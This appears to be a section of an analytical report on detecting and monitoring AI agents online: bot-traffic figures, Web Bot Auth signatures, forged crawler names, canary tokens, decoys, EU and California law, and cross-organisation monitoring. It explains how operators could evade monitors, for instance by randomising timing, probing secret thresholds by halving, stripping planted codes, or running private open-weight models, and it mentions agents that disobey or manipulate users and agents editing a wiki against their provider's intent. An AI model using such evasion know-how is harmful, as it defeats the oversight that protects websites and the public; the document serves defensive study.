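In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it an open question whether these campaigns influence public opinion. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) found that campaigns had become faster and larger, powered by what they call "AI slop". They recall that many researchers had expected AI to make campaigns more sophisticated.

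The known cases give the sceptics some support. The earlier Iranian network's Instagram accounts had about 41,000 followers but received little engagement from real users. IntelEye's co-founder said its agents' comments attracted little engagement, though he had an obvious reason to play down their influence. The later Iranian network's memes found an audience, with 79,400 followers, but not all of those were necessarily real, and the count doesn't show whether the memes changed anyone's mind.

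This evidence comes almost entirely from detected campaigns. Careless operators may be easier to catch and less persuasive, so the known campaigns could be less effective than the hidden ones. The Zurich accounts are an exception because their operators revealed them. Some members of the forum where they posted said the accounts had changed their minds, but members of that forum had asked to hear opposing arguments. It is still unknown how well similar accounts would persuade people who had not asked.

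## Does detection get easier when legitimate agents identify themselves?

Most automated visitors to websites index pages, collect text for AI training or carry out tasks for people, rather than run influence campaigns. If these visitors identify themselves, an observer can set them aside and study the rest. This would help a great deal if nearly all of them did it, but many still don't.

### How much traffic is automated?

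The best-known figure for bot traffic comes from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for more than 20% of websites. PPC Land (2026) reported that bots made 57.4% of requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network in the week to 5 June. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, writing for Cloudflare in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, made the broader claim that bots account for more than half of all internet traffic. But a page request counts once whether the visitor reads the page for an hour or closes it immediately, and streaming a two-hour film adds almost no page requests. Bots' share of requests also differs from their share of visitors. If each bot requested ten times as many pages as each person, bots making 57.4% of requests would be only about 12% of visitors.

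Other companies get different results. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* that the French technology group Thales put bots at 53% and dated the crossover to 2023. No company sees the whole web, and there is no standard way to measure bot traffic. Cloudflare's share also varies widely by place, reaching 92.8% in Gibraltar according to Hello Partner (2026), which probably reflects the servers there more than the residents. All these counts include errors made by the companies' bot detectors. The companies also sell protection against bots, so they benefit from large numbers.

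According to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, agents made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025, and nearly all the rest came from programs that collect web pages. The security company HUMAN found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms had grown by 7,851% in a year, but from a tiny base.

Consumer agents have since spread quickly. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, in the United States in September 2026. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people had set up accounts. On 2 December, OpenAI opened its rival, Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases.

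Automation is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing. In *Population Two Arrives*, Gosschalk describes asking Muse to book a United Airlines flight. Muse found no connection built for agents, so it opened a browser, logged in to his account and made the booking. Muse runs on a computer in Meta's cloud, so a site that checks for familiar devices would detect a longstanding customer logging in from an unknown machine, as it would if someone had stolen his password.

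### Names, addresses and signatures

The simplest way for software to identify itself is to give its name in the user agent, a line that any web request can include. OpenAI uses the name GPTBot when it collects training data, OAI-SearchBot for search, and ChatGPT-User when a user's question leads ChatGPT to open a page. A website can set rules for each name in a public file called robots.txt, though OpenAI warns that the rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person started the request. The sender writes the user agent, so anyone can copy a name.

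Operators can also publish the internet addresses their software uses, so websites can check visitors' addresses against the list. An address is much harder to fake than a name, because the website sends its reply there. But lists go out of date, and cloud companies rent the same addresses to different customers. Panero, in *OpenAI Use Case*, called such lists "brittle and clunky" when he explained why OpenAI wanted something better.

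The newest method, Web Bot Auth, uses cryptographic signatures. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out how it works:

1. The operator creates two matching keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
2. For each request, the agent uses the private key to sign the name of the website, the times when the signature starts and expires, and the web address of the public key.
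3. The agent sends the signature along with the request.
4. The website fetches the public key, or uses a saved copy, and checks that it matches the signature.

A valid signature proves only that someone with the private key signed those details, not that the operator is honest or that the website permits the visit. Anyone can register a new domain and start signing, so a website still has to decide which domains to trust. If the signature covers only the website's name, someone who intercepts it can reuse it on that website until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours.

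Meunier and Major published this version as a working draft on 1 September 2026. Signing is voluntary, whereas EU investment firms must report codes that identify trading algorithms.

### Scanners that posed as AI crawlers

The security company GreyNoise found that automated scanners forged six crawler names belonging to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity between 28 July and 23 August 2026. Their user agent for ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, matched the real one character for character. Another name, Google-Extended, is used only in robots.txt. No Google crawler sends it, so all 263,849 sessions with that name were forgeries.

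The scanners behaved quite unlike real crawlers. They requested files that hold passwords and cloud access keys, and never requested robots.txt. Anthropic's real crawler never requested such files, and 12% of its requests were for robots.txt. A single visit without a robots.txt request is only weak evidence of a scanner, because crawlers save a copy of the file. But if each request had an independent 12% chance of being for robots.txt, the chance that none of 100 requests would be for it is about three in a million.

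Traffic under the six names also had a population-level signature. It came from the same 824 addresses, in almost identical volumes for each name, through software with the same technical fingerprint. Four competing companies would be very unlikely to produce that pattern. None of the addresses appeared on the companies' published lists.

A more careful operator could request robots.txt and vary the volumes, but could not easily send requests from Anthropic's addresses, or produce Anthropic's signature without stealing its key. Address and signature checks expose the false name, but don't show who ran the scanners or whether an LLM was involved.

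### Which agents sign their requests?

| Agent | Does it sign? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser | Yes |
| Google-Agent | Some requests, as an experiment |
| Agents using Amazon's AgentCore Browser | If the developer turns signing on |
| Meta's Muse | It did not identify itself to websites in Gosschalk's tests |

The first entry comes from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, which does not mention Dots. At launch, the Cloud browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments, so this documentation does not show whether OpenAI's agent for shopping and email signs its requests. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* advises websites to also keep checking addresses, because many genuine requests have no signature. In Amazon's *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth*, signing is an optional feature for developers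 who build their own agents.

An agent that signs its requests may still use an ordinary browser's user agent. In August 2025, Willison noticed that ChatGPT's agent identified itself as Chrome in its user agent and as ChatGPT only in the signed part of the request. A website that checked only the user agent would have classified it as a human visitor.

Operators also have reasons not to sign. Gosschalk, whose company sells bot detection, expects agents to identify themselves at the checkout, where this helps a payment go through, but not at the login page, where it may get them blocked. Amazon's decision to bar Meta's shopping agent, Muse, from shopping on its site (Fielding, *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*, 21 September 2026) supports his concern. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) reports that Amazon relied on its conditions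 of use because Muse had no user-agent name to list in robots.txt. Agents have no reason to sign if a website blocks all of them, and *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

### Removing the verified agents

Suppose a website receives 1,000,000 sessions: 500,000 from people, 490,000 from legitimate agents and 10,000 from hostile agents that try stolen passwords. A detector flags 90% of agents and 1% of people, but it can't tell legitimate agents from hostile ones. The website first removes every session with a trusted signature, then runs the detector on the rest.

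| Legitimate agents that sign | Sessions flagged | Share of flagged sessions that are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 455,000 | 2% |
| 50% | 234,500 | 4% |
| 90% | 58,100 | 15% |
| 99% | 18,410 | 49% |
| All | 14,000 | 64% |

When half the legitimate agents identify themselves with signatures, nearly all flagged sessions are still harmless. Detection improves mainly when the last few legitimate agents start to sign. After that, most of the sessions still flagged by mistake belong to people, and signatures can't reduce those errors.

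Meunier and Major warn that a website cannot tell from a missing signature whether the sender is a person, a program or someone trying to hide. In the example, nearly all unsigned sessions come from people even when every legitimate agent signs, so an unsigned session is suspicious only if it also looks automated.

A website can also use signed sessions as labelled examples of how verified agents behave on its pages. These examples would help it recognise an unsigned agent that runs on the same software, but hostile operators can choose software that no legitimate agent uses.

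Filtering out verified traffic can also remove the agents an observer most needs to see. On DseWiki, for example, a filter that trusted everything from OpenAI would have hidden the traffic from ChatGPT-User. Observers should therefore put verified agents in a separate group and still check them for unusual behaviour. If they find any, they already know whom to contact.

### Canary text and decoys

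An observer can also find undisclosed software by planting information for it to collect. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* to find out which scrapers (programs that collect web pages) supply which chatbots. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies, each with ten details that changed from visitor to visitor. One scraper might read that Alice came from New York, and another that she came from Los Angeles. Two months later, the team asked 22 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot answered "Los Angeles", its information had probably come through the second scraper.

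A chatbot could also guess a detail correctly by chance, so the team required at least two matches with the same scraper. Each site had an average of 592 distinct visitors, and the smallest set of possible details had 4,761 values. A random guess from that set would match some visitor about 12% of the time, but two guesses would both match the same visitor only about once in 38,000 tries. Because the researchers chose the details, they could estimate how often coincidences would happen.

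Eighteen chatbots returned planted details. Ten repeated text that the sites had shown only to the search crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave. Six used text collected under the names of ordinary browsers, and one of these, Kimi, had used many different browser names. The websites' records would have shown the visits made under browser names as coming from people's browsers, with nothing to connect them to a chatbot.

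The method works only if the collected text reappears somewhere the observer can look. An agent that reads a page and buys a ticket may never repeat any of its text. A scraper could also visit under several names and compare the copies, which would expose the planted details. The experiment covered only 20 small websites, and all the questions came from one university network, so it may have missed other scrapers.

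Decoy servers are a simpler trap. They have no real users, so anyone who connects is worth investigating, much as nearly every recent edit on DseWiki came from an agent. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* describes a worldwide network of decoys that the company uses to study attackers. TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* reports that one decoy imitating an exposed AI system recorded more than 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026.

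Decoys greatly reduce false positives, but they can't measure how common agents are on ordinary websites, because they attract software that searches the internet for weaknesses. An agent that posts on one political forum has no reason to visit them.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. An amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. Organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person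 has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

These duties protect people rather than web servers. The first rule clearly covers an agent that chats with a customer, but Article 50 does not expressly require an agent to identify itself when it only loads pages or fills in a form.

California's bot disclosure law, in force since 1 July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message and so encourage a sale or influence a vote in an election. Operators who clearly disclose the bot are not liable. The law covers only accounts whose posts or actions are all, or substantially all, automated, which leaves out many accounts that a person and a model share. It would probably not have covered the University of Zurich's undisclosed accounts on Reddit, because they were not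 selling anything or seeking votes.

### The case for staying anonymous

People have good reasons to use the web without identifying themselves. Someone might send an agent to read about an illness, look for a lawyer or visit a site that their government dislikes. If websites refuse unsigned traffic, these users may have to choose between privacy and access. Small developers' agents could also lose access if websites trust only the signatures of a few large companies.

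One reply is that a signature can identify the company without identifying the customer. If all of a provider's agents sign with the same key, a website can't use the signature alone to tell the provider's customers apart. Meunier and Major advise operators not to tie keys to individual people for this reason, but their protocol does not offer anonymous authentication. The provider may still know what each user did, and if someone runs an agent at home with its own key, the signature singles out that person.

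Proof of personhood asks people to prove that they are human, rather than asking agents to identify themselves. Privacy objections are strongest where the proof depends on identity documents or biometric data. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans people's irises. In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop collecting such data. People can't change their irises after a leak as they would a password, and a record linking someone's accounts across websites would be valuable to a hostile government. People without documents, or who live far from a scanner, could also lose access.

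Supporters reply that cryptography can separate the identity check from later use of the credential. An issuer confirms once that someone is a real person and gives them a credential. The holder can then prove to a website that they have a valid credential without revealing which one, and can use a different pseudonym on each site. This answers much of the objection about tracking, but people still have to trust the issuer during the check, and the issuer decides who qualifies.

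A credential also doesn't prove that a person is typing, because its holder could lend it to an agent or sell it. But it can limit how many accounts each person has. A limit of one account per person would have cut Moltbook's 1.5 million agents to about 17,000. An operator who wanted more would have to recruit other people, which costs money and leaves further traces. The limit is most useful for things like online votes and reviews, where one person with a thousand accounts does the most damage. A website can require a credential for those and still let anyone read its pages anonymously.

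## Who could watch populations of agents, and what would they see?

Proof of personhood can limit how many accounts someone opens, but somebody still has to notice what the accounts do. The evidence is usually split between organisations. A website's owner can see that an agent is attacking it but not whose agent it is. The company that supplies the model can see the customer's account but not what the agent does with the model's answers. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, call this the observability gap. Their example is the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody linked it to OpenAI until the two companies' separate investigations came together.

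### What each observer can see

| Observer | Are agents present? | How many? | Which belong together? | Who runs them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Often clear | Among its own visits | Visits with shared software or addresses | Rarely clear, unless they sign |
| Social platform | Often clear | Among its own accounts | Often clear | Sometimes clear |
| Market supervisor | Algorithms, yes | Algorithms in reported trades | Clear within a firm | The firm |
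| Cloud or model provider | Often clear | Among its own customers | Accounts with shared payments or prompts | The customer's account |
| AI company, for its own agents | Known | Known | Clear if it checks their messages | Known |
| Outside researcher | Clear if they are careless | Rough estimates | Clear if they leave public links | Rarely clear without confirmation |

A website's records cover page requests, connection details and, with extra code, mouse movements and typing. Owners can use these records to detect common automation software and, if they know the detection method's error rates, to estimate how many visitors use it. But *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that a service has data only on its own part of an agent's activity. If an agent sends one message through the contact forms of 1,000 websites, each owner gets a single ordinary message.

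A social platform has each account's full history, sign-in emails, devices and internet addresses, so it is well placed to work out which accounts belong together. It can't see planning that happens elsewhere, and it usually can't tell which model wrote a post. Outsiders can't check its totals, which was part of the problem with Twitter's 5% figure.

The codes that firms report let market supervisors count and group trading algorithms and trace orders to a firm, but don't show which algorithms are LLM agents. Supervisors also don't see trades on unregulated exchanges.

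A cloud company can see who rents its computers, how much computing they use and which addresses they connect to. A model provider can also see the text going in and out of its models, though some business customers have agreements that the provider will keep no logs. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains*, a 2026 paper on cloud monitoring, considers checking customers' identities, examining what they run, and looking for unusual patterns of computing. It questions whether examining customers' work at the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable, and whether misuse would require enough computing to stand out.

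The cost of running an agent also gives reason to doubt that computing patterns would reveal agents. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a very active agent might produce 5 million tokens (word fragments) a day, at a cost of about $75. A thousand such agents on one account would cost $75,000 a day, which a provider might notice. If they were spread over a thousand accounts, each account could look like an ordinary software developer's.

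A company that runs its own agents knows how many it launched and which model they use, but it may not know what they are doing. *AgentSpy* (2026) warns that an agent's own record of its actions is evidence only as far as the agent cooperates, and presents a tool that directly observes what the agent does on the computer. Somebody also has to look at the records. OpenAI was best placed to recognise the wiki agents early, because it had not meant them to write to websites at all. A single outgoing edit would have been enough to raise an alarm, without any statistics. Microsoft, whose cloud carried nearly all the edits, would have had more trouble recognising the agents, because the edits came at little more than one a minute.

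Outside researchers can study public posts, edit histories, code repositories and databases of reported incidents. These researchers are independent of the companies, but they rarely learn who runs an agent unless someone confirms it. Even very large public datasets have this weakness. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined 177,000 tools that agents can connect to, and reported that download counts make it hard to identify particular groups of users. Model providers' data can link accounts to groups of users, but providers probably don't monitor the highest-stakes uses.

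### Agents on private machines

The hardest agents to observe run on the operator's own computer with an open-weight model, which anyone can download. No model provider receives their requests, and no cloud company bills the operator. Bollinger and colleagues say outsiders can see almost no traces of these agents, and Chan and colleagues note that a malicious operator could choose this setup to avoid detection.

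Several experts whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed doubted this was an immediate threat. A software engineer described models running on computers that cost less than $5,000 as "really not that smart". This limitation is less reassuring for tasks that need little reasoning. Commenting on a news story, for example, takes far less skill than breaking into a company. The operators of the Chinese, Iranian and Israeli influence campaigns reported in September 2026 used open models. An operator can also rent more powerful computers, although a cloud company might then notice a very large deployment.

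An agent running on a private machine has no provider to monitor it. If it posts on a forum, the forum still has the same records as it would for any other agent, so the lack of a provider mainly makes it harder to find out who is responsible. If the agent contacts only private individuals, a report from one of them may be the only outside evidence that it exists.

### What open-source intelligence can find

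Open-source intelligence means investigating with information anyone can obtain, such as public posts, company filings and records of who registered a web address. Bollinger and colleagues studied whether this kind of investigation could detect AI systems operating outside human control. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and human rights investigation, then rated 12 traces using the interviews and published research.

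| Trace | Feasibility | Value for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations, shared by users, in which an AI disobeys or manipulates | High | High |
| Output far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needs | High | High |
| Traffic to model providers | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies of a system | Low, but high with regulatory access | High |
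| Procurement, budget and regulatory records | High | Medium |
| Public code and leaked access keys | High | Medium |
| Incident databases | High | Medium |
| Software suppliers' security records | Medium | Medium |
| Habits in how agents choose domains and cloud services | Medium | Medium |
| Decisions that a person would be unlikely to make | Medium | Medium |
| Continuous activity at a non-human pace | Medium | Low |

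Traffic to model providers rates highly because an agent that depends on one of the best models can't avoid producing it. These models need at least 8 to 16 specialised chips, so few companies run them, and the agent has to contact its provider at every step of its reasoning. A cybersecurity director called monitoring this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". Canale and Soulis's tests on company computers support this, because their detector avoided false alarms by checking for connections to AI services.

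However, this works only for someone who can see the agent's outgoing connections, such as an employer or an internet provider. The owner of a website the agent visits can't see them. So many developers now use AI services that the volume of traffic to them is, by itself, weak evidence of an agent, and Bollinger and colleagues expect agents to stand out only when the scale or timing is unusual.

Non-human pacing scores poorly because an operator can easily disguise it. All three experts who assessed it were sceptical. One recalled that attackers had learned to randomise the timing of their actions, and that defenders then tried to recognise the randomising methods. Another expected a rogue agent to act only during office hours. The third thought that an agent with no deadline might work at an ordinary pace without trying to deceive anyone. Timing can still catch agents that don't try to hide,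 such as one active on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break.

The same three experts preferred to look at what an agent produces. They argued that a human attacker usually does the minimum, while an agent might disguise an entire program when renaming a few variables would do. This is a plausible hypothesis, but the experts had no confirmed cases to test it on. Other interviewees were pessimistic about technical detection in general. A security engineer said of automatic anomaly detection, "we never really succeeded at that", and a software engineer advised using the same security practices for agents as for people.

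The paper came out on 23 June 2026, the day after the main activity on DseWiki stopped and more than two months before outsiders recognised the agents there. It says that there was no confirmed real incident to test its framework against. The wiki findings support its judgement that outsiders can discover such agents from public material. They also support its emphasis on output, although outsiders recognised the agents by their names and messages rather than by excessive thoroughness. Timing was more useful than the paper's low rating suggests, because the agents worked at superhuman speed and made little attempt to hide it.

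The discoveries are a poor test of whether traffic to model providers deserves its high rating. OpenAI ran both the agents and the model, so requests between them probably never crossed a network where an outsider could have seen them.

### Asking a provider to search its logs

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect what a victim sees with what a model provider sees. An authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, plants distinctive information where the agent will read it and records when it does. The body then asks providers to search their logs from a narrow period around that time for the same information. A provider that finds a match can warn or suspend the customer, or give investigators the details through a legal process. On DseWiki, for example, someone could have put a random code on the front page, which hundreds of agents were editing, and asked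 the main AI companies to look for it.

An operator can remove such codes by having software rewrite everything before the model reads it. The team therefore also tested combinations of ordinary features, such as a conversation's mood and topic, which can survive rewording. Suppose each feature occurs independently in 20% of conversations, and 10,000 conversations are active. About three would contain a particular set of five features by coincidence, but the probability that any would contain a particular set of nine is only about 0.5%.

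In tests, codes identified agents almost perfectly when the operator wasn't trying to evade them, and the combinations still worked after rewriting. The tests used synthetic conversations, archived web pages and a purpose-built hacking agent, not a provider's real logs. The method fails if the provider keeps no logs, if the agent never reads the planted text, or if the operator runs the model privately.

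### Monitoring whole populations

Planted information traces one agent at a time. Chan and colleagues proposed three broader measures. Identifiers would show that an agent was involved and possibly which one. Real-time monitoring would raise an alarm when the combined activity of many agents crossed a threshold, for example if the prices they set began to move together. Activity logs would let investigators reconstruct events afterwards. Real-time monitoring doesn't require anyone to store logs, which helps privacy, but it can find only problems that can be recognised immediately. To trace harms that develop slowly, companies might have to keep records long after an agent has stopped running.

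*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a controlled marketplace in which every agent would need an identity tied to a legal owner. Automated "circuit breakers", like those that pause trading on stock exchanges, would respond to danger in stages. They might first slow particular agents or charge them more, and in an extreme case pause all non-essential activity.

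Operators can evade a threshold once it is published. If a site investigates accounts that send more than 100 messages an hour, an agent can send 99 or use a second account. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the triggers to change and stay secret, as in financial audits. Secrecy alone is weak protection if agents can see when they have triggered a response. An operator with disposable accounts could find a fixed limit between 1 and 1,000 messages an hour in about ten attempts, by halving the range each time. Changing the limit or delaying the response would make this harder. Secret rules also make it harder for people to appeal when a monitor flags them by mistake.

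A threshold based on past behaviour has a different weakness. Helm and colleagues put the same questions to every agent at regular intervals and condense the changes in their answers into one measure for the whole group. An alarm sounds if the measure moves too far from its average over a past period. If that period moves forward over time, slow changes may not trigger the alarm. For example, a measure that rises by a hundredth of a standard deviation at each step will have risen by eight standard deviations after 800 steps, but it will be only about one standard deviation above its average over the previous 200 steps.

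Helm and colleagues conjecture that any monitor that reduces such misses will raise more false alarms about ordinary learning. Running a fixed baseline alongside the moving one would reveal slow changes, but a person would have to decide whether they were harmless. The method also assumes that the monitor can question every agent, which nobody can do on the open web.

Someone also has to run the monitor, and *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, finds that open environments have no natural operator for it. The company that runs a shared marketplace can map which agents influence which others. On the open web, no company sits between all the agents, and nobody has the standing to issue identities to all of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that adversaries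 can get around most methods of monitoring the wider AI ecosystem.

### Combining evidence and protecting privacy

Separate observers could combine their evidence instead. Suppose five platforms each find suspicious activity 1.5 standard errors above normal, too little for any of them to act on. If the five results are independent, the combined excess is 1.5 × √5, or about 3.4 standard errors. The platforms would need to share only totals, not anyone's records. But if a news event had made people more active on all five, combining the totals would make a false alarm look more convincing.

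Linking accounts across platforms takes more sensitive data, such as internet addresses or payment details. The US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, already collects identifying information on traders above a certain size so it can combine their accounts at different brokers. As agents take over people's errands, records of agents' activity will also reveal details of people's lives, and Chan and colleagues warn that governments or companies could use these records for surveillance. They recommend giving each party the least detail it needs. Some might receive only totals, others records without names, and investigators could request identifiable records if they showed a compelling need.

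Companies may not share even totals voluntarily. One interviewee told Bollinger and colleagues that voluntary sharing of AI safety data was "deeply unlikely" and that regulation was the only realistic way to obtain it. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that companies can generally meet the EU AI Act's duties to update risk assessments and documentation through periodic reports, which may not let regulators monitor agents effectively.

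### Who would investigate an alarm?

If a monitor checks 1,000 measures every hour and raises an alarm whenever one is more than three standard deviations above or below its mean, it will produce about 65 false alarms a day, even if the data are normally distributed and nothing is wrong. Investigating them at half an hour each would take four people a full working day.

Those people also need the authority to investigate. The DseWiki moderator could only delete the agents' posts. Tomašev and colleagues call for several independent overseers with the power to investigate and intervene, though they warn that powerful interests could capture the central machinery. Intervention is even harder outside a controlled marketplace. Reid and colleagues find it unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted activity across many companies' systems.

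Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitoring body that is independent of AI companies and could begin with philanthropic funding. It would not be a regulator and could not compel anyone to share data. Government AI safety institutes could help it approach companies, but the early institutes can't compel companies to cooperate either. It might well find the next case like DseWiki sooner, but it would probably still depend on the company responsible to explain what had happened.

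### What a population-level signal can justify

A population-level signal is weak evidence about any one account, so one reasonable rule is to act on that signal alone only when the action does little harm to people wrongly affected.

| Action | Evidence that could justify it |
|---|---|
| Collect more data or read a sample of posts | An unexplained surplus |
| Ask a provider to search its logs | A surplus that ordinary causes don't explain, plus a specific trace and time to search for |
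| Slow traffic for a limited period | A surplus that is overloading a service or helping an attack |
| Delay a decision based on votes or comments | Strong evidence that agents or linked accounts affected the total |
| Suspend an account or withhold a payment | Evidence about that account, with a chance to appeal |
| Publicly name an operator | Independent evidence of who is responsible, such as payment records or a confirmation |

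The test described earlier flagged 9,000 agents and 49,500 people. Delaying every flagged account once by two seconds would hold those people up for about 27 hours in total, while suspending the accounts would shut all of them out. Although most of the flagged accounts are human, the delay is easy to defend, but suspending them would be hard to justify.

Even small burdens can be unfair if they keep falling on the same people, which could happen with the Telegram detectors because their errors are uneven. A platform should check who is affected by the restriction and set an end date for it.

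Urgent harm can justify blocking an action before anyone knows who is behind it. For example, a website can refuse a login attempt that uses a stolen password, whether it came from a person, a script or an LLM agent. But suspending an account for being automated requires evidence from that account, such as a long run of actions too fast for any person. The site also needs a rule against automation, because plenty of software posts with permission.
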